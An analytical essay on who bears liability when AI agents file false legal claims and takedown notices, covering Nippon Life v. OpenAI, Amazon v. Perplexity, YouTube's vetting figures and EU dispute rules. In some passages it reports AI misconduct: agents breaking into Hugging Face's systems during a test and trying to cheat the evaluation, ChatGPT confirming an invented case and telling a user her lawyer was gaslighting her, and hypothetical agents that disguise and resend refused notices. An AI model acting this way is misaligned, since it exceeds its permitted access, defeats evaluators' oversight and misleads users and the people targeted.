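Federal judges can also order a litigant with a long record of frivolous or harassing cases to get permission before filing another one. Because such an order restricts access to the courts, the Ninth Circuit requires the judge to give the person a chance to object, set out the record of abusive filings, explain why they were frivolous or harassing, and keep the order narrow.

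In *Molski v. Evergreen Dynasty Corp.* (2007), the Ninth Circuit upheld the use of such an order against mass filing. Jarek Molski, who used a wheelchair, had filed about 400 lawsuits against businesses over poor access for disabled people, often alleging nearly identical injuries. Many of the businesses probably had broken the access rules, but the trial judge found that Molski had exaggerated his injuries to extract settlements. The order required him to get permission before filing more such cases in the federal courts of central California. The Ninth Circuit also upheld a similar restriction on his law firm, which had produced the complaints.

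These orders suit a user who directs an agent to file hundreds of baseless lawsuits, because the judge can act on the whole pattern. They do little about the recent growth in pro se cases, since most of the plaintiffs whose complaints showed signs of AI were first-time filers. An order also usually covers only the court that issued it, and an agent can prepare a complaint for another court in minutes.

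## Dividing liability among user, filing service and AI developer

Rule 11 and section 512(f) work best when the person who signs a claim also chose the target and judged the facts. Using an AI agent can divide those steps among the claimant, the filing service that runs the agent, and the developer that built the model. If the claim is false, each may be able to say truthfully that it never decided to file the claim.

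### What each party knows and controls

| | Claimant | Filing service | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | What it owns and whom it has licensed | How often its claims fail, if it keeps track | How often the model makes things up in general |
| Controls | Whom it hires and what it asks for | Which pages the agent opens, and whether a person looks before it files | Training, refusals, terms of use and account closures |
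| Gains | The removal, or whatever a lawsuit brings in | A fee per notice or per month | A subscription or a usage charge |
| Can pay | A film studio can, a person suing over lost benefits usually can't | Often little, and it may be abroad | The largest developers can |

The filing service can usually prevent the most errors, because it decides whether the agent has to open a page before reporting it. But it can't know that a photographer licensed a picture to a blog last year unless she tells it. A developer that runs its own model can close an account that sends thousands of baseless notices, but it rarely has the contracts or catalogues that would show whether a particular notice is true.

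The party most at fault may also have the least money. A judgment against a small company with no assets compensates nobody, so injured parties tend to look for another party involved who can pay.

Some claims involve only two parties. A person who asks a chatbot for a legal motion and files it herself uses no filing service. A publisher that runs its own agent on a downloaded model is both the user and the filing service, and the model's developer cannot see or stop what the agent does.

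### Legal routes to each party

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Software can't be an agent in this sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US case law that courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. When an AI agent files a claim, the client is therefore the principal, the filing service is the client's legal agent, and the model is a tool.

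A principal is generally liable for false statements that its agent makes to outsiders with its authority, even if the principal never saw them. A publisher that hires a service to send notices therefore can't escape liability just because it approved none of them. But the publisher is liable under this rule only if the service acted unlawfully, which it may not have done if it didn't know that a notice was false.

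Replacing people with software can also mean that nobody has the relevant knowledge. If an employee of the service opens a page, sees that it has nothing to do with the client's book and reports it anyway, the employee knows the notice is false. The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees and agents learn on the job. But if a model opens the same page and records the mismatch in a log that nobody reads, no person knows the notice is false. A court could decide that a company knows whatever its system has recorded, but that would stretch a test based on what the sender actually believed.

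A negligence claim doesn't require knowledge, but the target would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her loss. Duty is the hardest of these to prove, because US courts are reluctant to let people who have no relationship with the defendant sue over carelessness that costs them only money, such as a month of advertising income. For takedown notices, the defendant could also argue that section 512(f) overrides state law, as courts have held for some related claims.

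Product liability makes a manufacturer responsible for a defective product. It would fit a case where a model often reports false matches between photographs and web pages, if the developer could have built a more reliable model. But these rules mainly cover injuries and damaged property, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

Abuse of process means using a court procedure for a purpose it isn't meant for, such as harassment, and people who knowingly help can be liable too. A takedown notice to YouTube isn't a court procedure, so the claim covers lawsuits but not ordinary takedowns.

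Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Utah adopted a narrower rule in 2024 for consumer protection cases. Under both laws, the target of a filing still has to prove the rest of its case. AB 316 also leaves other defenses in place, such as that the defendant didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. It doesn't affect the knowledge requirement in section 512(f) either. A filing service that says it didn't know a notice was false is disputing an element the target must prove, not blaming the AI, and a state can't change the elements of a federal claim.

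### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a lawsuit against her employer's disability insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. She took a payment and gave up all her claims, and the court dismissed the case permanently. The rest of this account comes from Nippon Life's (2026) complaint against OpenAI, filed in a Chicago federal court, and no court has yet tested most of its allegations.

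A year after settling, Dela Torre asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she couldn't. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and, on January 22, 2025, filed a motion to reopen the case. Nippon says ChatGPT wrote the motion.

The motion relied on Rule 60(b), which lets a court set aside a final order for reasons such as new evidence or fraud. She filed it two days before the one-year deadline. The fraud provision covers misconduct by the opposing party, but she used it to accuse her own former lawyer of pressuring her. The judge denied the motion in February, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had sued two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to that case.

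Accounts differ on how much she filed. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) reports at least 44 filings, and Nippon later put the total at over 60. The lists in Nippon's complaint add up to 88, with 31 in the first case and 57 in the second, after removing a duplicate. Nippon says it has spent about $300,000 in response, or roughly $3,400 for each of the 88.

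One filing, made a year after the case had closed, was a subpoena demanding documents within five days. Another cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, a decision that doesn't exist. When Nippon's lawyers asked ChatGPT about it, ChatGPT confirmed the citation and summarized the case. After Nippon's lawyer got extra time because he had been hurt in an accident, Dela Torre asked the court to make him prove his injuries.

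Nippon sued OpenAI over this, but not Dela Torre. It wants $300,000 in damages, another $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois. The table sets out Nippon's three claims and OpenAI's specific replies, as Houston Harbaugh's *When the Chatbot Reopens a Closed File* describes them.

| Claim | Nippon's theory | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | OpenAI knew about the settlement through the chats and induced Dela Torre to break it | Challenging a settlement doesn't breach it, and Illinois bars such claims over conduct in an earlier lawsuit |
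| Aiding abuse of process | ChatGPT drafted filings that were meant to punish Nippon | The tort requires misuse of a court power, such as an arrest or seizure, and not just too many motions |
| Practicing law without a license | ChatGPT did legal research, gave advice and drafted documents for a specific case | ChatGPT isn't a person, and only licensed attorneys can bring this claim |

OpenAI also invokes the litigation privilege, which protects people from being sued over what they file in court. Its broadest argument is that the user made the decisions. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, OpenAI told the court that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with ChatGPT's help and that whether her arguments were appropriate "is a question of her actions". It repeated the point in July, saying Nippon should take its complaints to the litigant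 and not the tool, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Law, Privilege Bar Insurer's Pro Se Legal Advice Suit* (2026). OpenAI adds that software that predicts the next word can't intend to break up a contract or knowingly help anyone abuse a court.

In its July 3 answer, Nippon argued that the court should ask whether a manufacturer is responsible for what its tool does, not whether anyone can sue the tool. It cited cases about hiring software, a companion chatbot and a website that generated demand letters to insurers. It also relied on *MDY v. Blizzard*, about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. That case supports Nippon less than Nippon suggests, because the Ninth Circuit left the interference claim for trial. The program was also made to do something the game's terms prohibited, whereas most uses of ChatGPT don't breach any contract.

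Nippon is right that OpenAI can be responsible for a tool that has no mind. But two of its claims still require OpenAI to have known or intended something, and the complaint gives little evidence of that. Nippon says OpenAI knew about the settlement because Dela Torre described it to ChatGPT, and because OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to monitor conversations. If telling a chatbot something were enough to inform its developer, OpenAI would know the private affairs of hundreds of millions of people. As for the monitoring, Nippon doesn't identify any employee who read Dela Torre's conversations.

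Product liability for defective design may fit the facts best, though Nippon didn't plead it as a separate claim. In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, the lawyer Eran Kahana argues that this is really the kind of case Nippon has. Nippon alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to keep users engaged. A chatbot's tendency to endorse a frustrated client's suspicions about sound legal advice could count as a design flaw, even if nobody at OpenAI had heard of that client. Nippon would then have to overcome the usual limits on recovering purely financial losses.

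Judge Kness put OpenAI's motion to dismiss on hold while the court considered whether to reassign the case as related to Dela Torre's own lawsuits. The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Kalish (2026) reviewed it in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*.

### Practicing law without a license

Every US state allows only licensed attorneys to practice law, except when people represent themselves. Anyone may explain what Rule 60(b) is, but telling a particular person that she has grounds to use it, and drafting the motion, usually counts as practicing law. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, concludes that a human who did what ChatGPT allegedly did for Dela Torre would probably have broken this rule. Kalish thinks an unlicensed friend who did the same would clearly have broken it.

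It is less clear whether the rule covers OpenAI. Nippon Life sued under the Illinois Attorney Act, a law from the 1800s about unlicensed persons. Kalish points out that a 1917 statute forbidding corporations to provide legal services fits more obviously, but Nippon Life didn't use it. OpenAI changed its policies on October 29, 2025 to prohibit tailored legal advice, after Dela Torre had made most of her filings. Nippon Life says OpenAI already knew that people were using ChatGPT for legal help, and treats the timing as evidence of complicity. OpenAI could answer that it made the change in response to the risk.

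Even if Nippon wins on this point, licensing rules are a poor way to divide the cost of false claims. They exist mainly to protect clients from incompetent advice, and Nippon was the client's opponent. The order Nippon wants would also deny help to people with sound cases. Kahana objects that OpenAI gave ChatGPT no "refusal architecture", but a chatbot that refused every request to reopen a case would also turn away someone whose opponent had hidden evidence. It would have been more useful for ChatGPT to tell Dela Torre that the fraud provision doesn't cover complaints about one's own lawyer.

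For takedown notices this route hardly exists, because section 512 lets anyone the owner has authorized send one.

Courts continue to hold the user responsible. Pierga reports that in January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to penalize a plaintiff who had no lawyer and was suspected of citing invented cases, but said that people who represent themselves must "shoulder responsibility" for accuracy. A litigant in Michigan had to pay $2,900 for citing invented cases. A penalty of that size may make a user more careful, but it would cover only about 1% of what Nippon says it spent.

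### Whether an AI agent can have intent

To answer OpenAI's argument about intent, Nippon cites *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 paper by the legal scholars Gervais and Nay. As Kalish summarizes it, they find that AI agents show behavior the law traditionally associates with intent: persisting toward a goal, adapting when something fails and planning without human correction. Courts can't observe anyone's thoughts, so they infer intent from conduct. If a man tries three locked doors and then a window, a jury may conclude that he meant to get in. An AI agent that rewrites a rejected notice and sends it to the uploader's distributor behaves in much the same way.

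OpenAI replies that persistence isn't enough and that the AI must have "desired" the outcome. That test is too strict, because under US tort law a person also intends a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow, even if they don't want it.

A better objection is that persistence may show only that an agent was trying to get a video removed, which is lawful if the claim is true. Section 512(f) is concerned with whether the agent was trying to make a false statement. A log in which the agent records that a video contains none of the client's music, then writes a notice saying that it does, would be better evidence of that. Behavioral criteria such as persistence and adaptation may also be too easy to meet, since a chess program adapts to its opponent's moves.

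Nippon has also pointed to how OpenAI described its own agents after they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. OpenAI called them "hyperfocused" and said they were trying to "cheat the evaluation", which doesn't sound much like a machine that only guesses words. Nippon can fairly point out the contrast, but those agents were different from the chatbot that Dela Torre used in early 2025. Engineers also use words like "trying" for convenience, without making a claim about legal intent.

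Even if a court accepted Gervais and Nay's argument, it would still need to decide whose intent the agent's behavior represents, since the agent can't be sued or pay damages. Nippon argues that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model. But training creates general tendencies, and interference with a contract requires an intention to disrupt that particular contract. The argument is stronger against whoever is watching the agent. If a filing service sees its agent disguise and resend notices that a platform has refused, and leaves it running, the agent's persistence is evidence of what the service was willing to accept.

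### Who acts when an agent uses a website

Judge Milan Smith took up a similar problem for the Ninth Circuit in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* on August 4, 2026. Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site. When Perplexity didn't, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop.

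The Ninth Circuit lifted that order. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, which Smith read as meaning a person. The assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) also stresses that it was the user's browser that communicated with Amazon.

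The Ninth Circuit's decision in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity was the first by a federal appeals court on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court ruled narrowly and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims", as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The decision may also change, because on August 18 Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). Amazon argues that the ruling weakens website owners' power to set terms for AI agents entering their systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

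Section 512(f) imposes liability on "any person" who knowingly misrepresents infringement, so an AI agent can't be the defendant in a suit over a false claim either.

The rest of the ruling applies only in part to filing services. When a Comet user gives the assistant a task, the user's own computer contacts the site. A filing service typically runs its agent on its own machines and submits notices through its own account. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the service would then be the one acting, even though the client wanted the result. The ruling therefore helps a developer that supplies a tool more than a service that operates one. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, thinks courts will now look closely at how much a provider does for its users. He also thinks a provider could become the responsible party by crossing an "undefined and currently invisible line".

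The hacking law is also mainly a criminal statute, so the court resolved doubts in the defendant's favor, partly out of concern that ordinary users could become criminals. A lawsuit under section 512(f) is civil, so judges don't have that reason for caution. Hacking law covers access to a system, but a false claim causes harm through its content, so knowing whose browser submitted a notice doesn't establish who is responsible for the false statement in it.

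Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, which spread across the early internet and disabled parts of it. A court convicted the worm's author, who had released it himself, whereas a shopping assistant has a user who tells it what to do. Masnick adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to face hacking charges over agents that broke into other companies' systems during tests, partly because no human decided to break in. A false notice that no human decided to send raises the same difficulty wherever the law requires knowledge.

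### One thousand notices, fifty of them false

Suppose a photographer pays a filing service $1,000 to protect her pictures. Its agent finds 1,000 web pages and sends a notice about each, and she approves none of them individually. Fifty are false, and each wrongful removal costs the target $50, for a total of $2,500. The errors have three causes (all the figures are invented):

- In 30 cases the agent reported a page without opening it, because the service had turned off that step to save money.
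- In 15 cases the photographer had licensed the picture but never gave the service a list of her licenses.
- In 5 cases the agent opened the page and described a picture that wasn't there.

| Rule | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only a person who knew a notice was false is liable, as under section 512(f) | Probably nobody | The targets lose $2,500 |
| The claimant answers for everything in her name | Photographer, $2,500 | She can't see how careful the service is |
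| Each party pays for its own carelessness | Service $1,500, photographer $750, and the last $250 is disputed | Every target has to find out what caused the error |
| The service pays, and can recover from a careless client | Service $1,750, photographer $750 | A small service may close or disappear |
| The developer pays | Developer, $2,500 | It can't see the licenses or turn the missing step back on |

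If opening a page costs two cents, the service could check all 1,000 pages for $20 and prevent $1,500 in losses. It will do this if it has to pay for the errors. If only the photographer pays, the service will check only if she knows to insist. If neither pays, the service has no financial reason to check. The photographer could prevent $750 in losses by sending a list, but she would have no reason to send it if the service had to pay for all the losses.

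The developer could reduce errors like the five invented pictures, and an improvement would help every customer at once. This supports holding the developer liable when a model has a known, widespread flaw. But a service that pays for its errors already has a reason to switch to a more reliable model, so the developer would face some pressure to improve even without liability. Making the developer pay for all 50 errors would mostly charge it for other people's decisions. It might respond by refusing to help with legal claims, including ones like the 950 correct notices.

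The best rule for targets would probably let them collect the full amount from either the photographer or the service, and leave those two to divide the cost by contract. A target then wouldn't have to investigate what went wrong inside a company she has never dealt with. A $2,500 penalty is heavy for a photographer who paid $1,000 and was right 95% of the time, but a two-cent check and a list of licenses would reduce the errors to five. Those would cost $250, or 25 cents per notice, which the service could add to its price.

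A specific warning could change the outcome under current law. If a platform told the service that every notice about one website was wrong and the agent kept reporting that site, the service would risk liability for willful blindness, and the photographer might be liable as its principal. If the platform also told the developer which account was responsible and the developer did nothing, the developer would have more difficulty arguing that it had merely supplied a tool.

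If these were 1,000 federal lawsuits, the photographer or a lawyer would have to sign each complaint and answer for it under Rule 11, because a filing service can't represent her in court. Although the licensing rules fit *Nippon* badly, here they would at least require one responsible human for each claim. The photographer would also owe $405,000 in filing fees.

For takedown notices, the choice of rule matters little while each target has to sue alone, since suing means paying a $405 fee to recover $50. Congress could set a minimum award, say $500 for each carelessly false notice. The 50 targets in the example could then together claim $25,000, ten times what they had lost. That would be enough to interest a lawyer, but it could also encourage people to post material in the hope of receiving a wrongful notice.

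## Safeguards where claims are received

Few targets will sue over a $50 loss, so their protection depends largely on how the platform, court or agency receiving a claim handles it. The recipient can make filing more expensive, catch more wrong claims, make it easier to object, or penalize bad senders itself. Each of these measures can also shut out people with valid claims.

### Access that depends on a sender's record

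YouTube offers better tools to senders who have used its public webform properly. A sender who submits one valid removal request through the webform gets access to the Copyright Match Tool, which looks for more copies of the removed video. Before granting access to more powerful tools, YouTube mainly looks for a history of complete and valid requests, and a refused applicant can reapply after 90 days. Content ID partners and a few other large senders also get the Enterprise Webform, a streamlined version for sending removal requests in bulk. TorrentFreak reports that YouTube regularly reviews access to Content ID and sometimes withdraws it.

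YouTube says attempted abuse is more than ten times as common on the webform as across its other removal tools. The table combines YouTube's request counts for the second half of 2023 with its reviewers' judgments.

| Tool | Requests | Likely false claims of ownership | Invalid requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public webform | 1.53 million | 6.17% | 6.48% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 2.22 million | 0.96% | 4.04% |
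| Enterprise Webform | 3.39 million | 0.00% | 1.34% |

The two restricted tools together had an abuse rate of about 0.38%, one-sixteenth of the public webform's. But much of that gap comes from the Enterprise Webform's low rate. The public webform's rate was only about six times that of the Copyright Match Tool alone.

These rates don't show how much abuse the vetting prevents. A film studio has little reason to pose as someone else, so it would probably send few false ownership claims through any form. A fraudster who can't get the better tools can still use the webform. If all these senders had used one open form and behaved the same way, about 1.6% of their requests would have been abusive. Sorting senders concentrates the abuse in the webform without necessarily reducing it. This still helps YouTube decide where its reviewers should spend their time, because the webform received only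 21% of the requests but about 82% of the likely false ownership claims.

The change in abuse rates after YouTube relaxed its rules is better evidence that vetting matters. In October 2021, YouTube began automatically giving senders access to the Copyright Match Tool after a single valid request. In the first half of that year, the abuse rate in the restricted tools was 0.2% or lower, according to YouTube figures quoted in *YouTube says it receives millions of incorrect video copyright takedown requests*. It was 0.5% or lower in late 2022, and the Copyright Match Tool's rate reached 0.96% a year later. Meanwhile the webform's rate fell from the 8.6% given in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* to 6.17%. The looser test probably let in more dishonest senders, although YouTube may also have become better at spotting them.

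A randomized trial could separate the effect of vetting from the effect of who applies. YouTube could give better tools to a random half of equally qualified applicants, then count the abusive requests each half sends through any tool. The people judging whether requests are abusive shouldn't know which tool was used, since they may look less closely at requests from trusted senders.

Vetting also has drawbacks. A new artist has to find copies of her work by hand, and a fraudster can build a good record with true claims before sending false ones. In 2021 US prosecutors charged two men with taking millions in advertising revenue through false claims on YouTube. Claimants can receive advertising money only through Content ID, so if the charges were right, the men had gained access to YouTube's most restricted tool.

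### What EU law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022), which has applied in full since February 2024, covers complaints about all illegal content, including copyright infringement. The table summarizes four of its articles. Most small companies are exempt from Articles 20, 21 and 23.

| Article | Rule | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | A notice should explain why the material is illegal, say exactly where it is, give the sender's name and email address, and state a good-faith belief that it is accurate | Fewer unsupported claims |
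| 20 | The platform must offer a free internal appeal for at least six months, and software alone may not decide it | More objections, and fewer errors left standing |
| 21 | Users can take a dispute to a certified independent body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform | The same |
| 23 | After a warning, the platform must stop processing notices or appeals for a time from anyone who often sends manifestly unfounded ones | A penalty without a lawsuit |

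Unlike section 512, Article 16 requires the sender to give reasons. This is an obstacle for a matching program that fills in stock sentences, but a language model can easily write a plausible explanation for any link. The explanation is still useful because a reviewer can check it against the page. Article 16 doesn't require the platform to verify the sender's name, so a notice sent under an invented name may still work.

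Platforms don't always follow these rules. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the German regulator, opened 26 proceedings in 2025, mainly over poor implementation of Article 16, Article 20 and the duty to give users reasons for a restriction.

People appeal in large numbers when appealing is free and carries no risk of a lawsuit. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms decided 45.3 million internal appeals and at least partly reversed the original decision in 39.1% of them. YouTube alone received about 7 million appeals, whereas uploaders worldwide sent it only about 267,000 counter-notices to webform removals in all of 2025. The comparison is loose because the appeals concern every kind of moderation decision, and for the same reason 39.1% is not an error rate for copyright claims. The reversal rate was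 9.6% at YouTube and 46.2% at TikTok, which suggests that the overall figure depends heavily on what each platform counts.

In the same six months, platforms imposed about 2.48 million suspensions under Article 23. A third were for repeatedly posting clearly illegal content, which the article also covers. Nearly all the rest, 1,654,304, were for unfounded appeals, and only 438 were for unfounded notices. YouTube imposed 1,516,915 of the suspensions for appeals, about one for every five appeals it received, so it may be counting something more routine than a ban. Even without YouTube, there were more than 300 suspensions over appeals for each one over notices. Platforms also punish notice senders under their own rules, and YouTube says it closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools. But Article 23, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*,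 treats unfounded notices and unfounded appeals alike, and platforms have evidently not applied it that way.

### Out-of-court dispute bodies

Very few users go beyond the internal appeal. The largest platforms reported 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 1,800 appeals they had rejected. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

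That success rate exaggerates how often platforms were wrong, because the dispute bodies often rule for the user when a platform doesn't supply the material. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish dispute body, made more than 7,000 of these default decisions. In the 3,000 or so cases where it could see the material, it sided with the user 59% of the time. User Rights, a German body, rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1% of cases with a full legal review. Some of the paper's authors work for User Rights, but counting its default decisions would make the platforms' record look worse than these figures do.

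Users who win a dispute with a platform often see no change. According to User Rights, people who complained about TikTok got what they wanted 69% of the time, compared with less than 7% for Meta's platforms. A fairer hearing can't correct many wrongful removals if the platform may ignore the result. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study published in November 2026, lists implementation and fees among five problem areas.

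### An experiment with refundable fees

Article 21 is based partly on a laboratory experiment. In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) had 148 students at Tilburg University play a game in 2018 and 2019 to study why platforms remove too much and creators object too little.

One player acted as the platform and had 15 seconds to judge whether a maze had a solution, which stood for deciding whether to remove a post. Of the two possible errors, only wrongly keeping a post up put the platform's earnings at risk. The other player, the creator, had 30 seconds to study the maze and could object. In half the sessions, a creator whose objection failed could appeal to an outside dispute body, which the researchers programmed to always be right.

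The creator started each round with 10 tokens and lost 4 if the platform removed the post. Objecting cost 2 tokens, and going to the dispute body cost 5 more. A creator who won there got back the 4 lost tokens and another 8 from the platform, enough to cover both charges with one to spare. After a removal, a creator who gave up had 6 tokens, one who fought to the end and won had 11, and one who fought and lost had −1. If *p* is the chance of winning, fighting to the end pays when

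11*p* − (1 − *p*) > 6,

so *p* has to be above about 58%. The fee therefore discouraged people who were merely guessing.

| Result | No dispute body | With the dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's initial decisions that were wrong removals | 30% | 19% |
| Removals that creators objected to | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Platform's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
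| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

Most of the improvement came from creators using the dispute body. They did so in 90 of 97 possible cases and won 58. Platforms made fewer wrong removals but wrongly left content up more often, so their first decisions were not significantly more accurate overall. First decisions did improve on easy mazes, where 74% were correct with the dispute body and 61% without it.

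The experiment shows that people contest notices far more often when winning is realistic and costs them nothing, even if they have to pay first. It can't show whether a dispute body discourages false claims, because the game had no claimant and exactly half of the notices were right whatever the players did. The game also left out the mistakes that real dispute bodies make and the risk that creators face a lawsuit or lose privacy.

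The European Commission's original proposal followed this model, but the final law made the user's fee optional and nominal. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) explains that the fee then disappeared because users can choose among dispute bodies, so one that charges loses cases to those that don't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it. An Italian body dropped its €10 fee, and Hungary's regulator set a similar one to zero in March 2026. All eleven bodies are now free for users, and the platform pays regardless of who wins.

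Sullivan and colleagues argue that a system meant to reward quality now rewards quantity. They write for an industry partnership whose members pay the fees, but the incentive is real, and it resembles that of a filing service paid for each notice it files. About half of the 8,749 cases that User Rights received were inadmissible. But confusion about the rules could explain many of those, and 15,000 disputes in six months is not a large number.

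The experiment also doesn't show that a refundable fee works better than free access, because it compared the fee only with having no dispute body. Free access could become a problem if AI agents start appealing automatically. If 1% of the users who lost an internal appeal in late 2025 had gone to a dispute body, there would have been about 276,000 disputes instead of 14,989. A €10 fee, returned to winners, would cost someone with a 59% chance of success €4.10 on average. That seems a reasonable fee to introduce if it's needed, provided that every dispute body has to charge it.

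### How governments and courts have responded

Public bodies responded explicitly in 56% of the 84 apparent AI-related surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made filing harder in 14 and made small redesigns to part of the service in 13.

Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. A fee is quick to introduce where a payment system already exists, and it would discourage someone from sending hundreds of requests on a whim. But people with a single sensible question would also have to pay, and opposition politicians called the plan undemocratic. In Japan, officials blocked submissions to a public consultation by IP address. Blocking is faster still but less precise, since everyone in an office or library may share an address.

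The Netherlands took a more selective approach to companies that challenged property tax valuations in bulk on behalf of homeowners. A reform stopped the companies from collecting fees on certain types of requests, but homeowners can still object themselves. This removes the reward for filing in bulk without raising the price of a claim, though some people with good objections may have relied on the companies to make them.

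Based on earlier surges, Schmitz and colleagues think measures like these would stop most surges, but they did not measure whether any of the recorded responses worked. They also warn that such measures most deter poor people and people less comfortable with computers. Many countries prohibit charging for welfare applications. Fees alone may not be enough, since the number of US federal cases brought by people without lawyers nearly doubled despite a $405 filing fee.

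Court measures have mostly been modest. Product Law Perspective, a blog by defense lawyers, notes that some US courts require litigants to disclose their use of AI while others don't. Disclosure could help researchers, but a judge can't use it to determine whether a filing is sound, and people who fear that a judge will distrust AI have a reason not to disclose. South Korea responded to AI-written civil filings by introducing a service for checking that case numbers are genuine. This seems more useful because it makes invented citations easier to catch and adds very little work for honest litigants.

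Courts could also limit filings once they become unreasonable. In the dispute behind *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, Graciela Dela Torre kept filing in a case that had already closed. Once a judge has refused to reopen a case, the court could require a litigant to get permission before filing another motion. Someone with new evidence could still explain it in a page, and the other side would not have to respond unless the judge allowed the motion.

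### Charging only for claims that fail

Friction deters weak claims quickly, but a flat fee charges people with good claims as much as people with bad ones. Other designs can deter the same weak claims while charging good claimants much less.

Suppose a successful claim is worth $50, filing is otherwise free, and an agency wants to discourage claims with less than a 40% chance of success. A flat fee of $20 does this for claimants who weigh the odds, because 40% of $50 is $20. So does a deposit of $33.33 that the agency returns if the claim succeeds:

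0.4 × $50 = 0.6 × $33.33.

| Design | Average cost to someone with a 90% chance | Average cost to someone with a 10% chance | Who it excludes, or where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $20 | $20 | $20 | People who can't spare $20 |
| Deposit of $33.33, returned on success | $3.33 | $30 | People who can't put down $33.33, even for a good claim |
| Bill for $33.33 after a failure | $3.33 | $30 | Senders who are anonymous or abroad may never pay |
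| Three free failures, then the same bill | Usually nothing | Nothing at first, then $30 | Senders can start again under new names |

The deposit is fairer on average but requires the most cash up front, so it could exclude more poor claimants than the flat fee unless the agency waives it for them. Billing afterward solves that problem if the agency can find the claimant. Allowing a few failed claims without charge is easiest on inexperienced people, who may need a try or two to learn the rules. But it would have little effect on the rise in federal lawsuits, where repeat filers seem to play only a small part. It suits takedown notices better, because filing services send so many of them.

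Someone who loses a close case has done nothing wrong, and fear of the charge might stop others from bringing similar ones. An agency could charge only for claims with no reasonable basis, much as Article 23 applies only to "manifestly unfounded" notices. But someone would have to make that judgment each time, which would take up some of the staff time the charge was meant to save.

Deposits also work badly on a platform that approves nearly everything, because people who file false claims usually get their deposits back. If a platform screens out 10% of false claims, and targets contest 1% of the rest and win 65% of those contests, a false claim fails only about 10.6% of the time. The deposit would have to be more than $420 to deter someone who gains $50 from each successful false claim. If targets contested half of the false claims that passed screening, about $77 would be enough. Making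 it easier for targets to object therefore makes deposits more effective.

US law is also an obstacle to requiring payment with a notice. Section 512 lists what a valid notice must contain, and payment isn't on the list, so a platform that ignored unpaid notices could lose its safe harbor. Congress would probably have to change the law first. A deposit on bulk notices could be tiny. Link-Busters reported about 3.2 billion links to Google in 2025, so a deposit of one cent per link, held for two weeks, would have tied up around $1.2 million of its money at any time.

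### Caps, identity checks and structured forms

A cap on the share of a sender's claims that are rejected would work better than a cap on the number it files, which would restrict the wrong senders. Link-Busters sends billions of links and apparently has a good record, while Enforcity sent Automattic only five or six unusable reports a day. A cap on the rejection rate would stop Enforcity within weeks and leave Link-Busters alone. It would work only if the recipient checked a sample of claims, because a platform that approves bad notices automatically has no rejections to count.

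Caps and repeat charges also depend on knowing who is filing, because otherwise a banned sender, or an agent acting for one, can open another account. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems for the most exposed services, which would allow automatic limits per person and could fill in known details for honest applicants. More than 100 jurisdictions have some such system, although quality varies greatly. It is still unclear how well these systems prevent surges. Identity checks can limit how often a person files but not how much they write, and South Korea, which has mandatory digital identity, still has courts in the dataset because AI made filings more complex.

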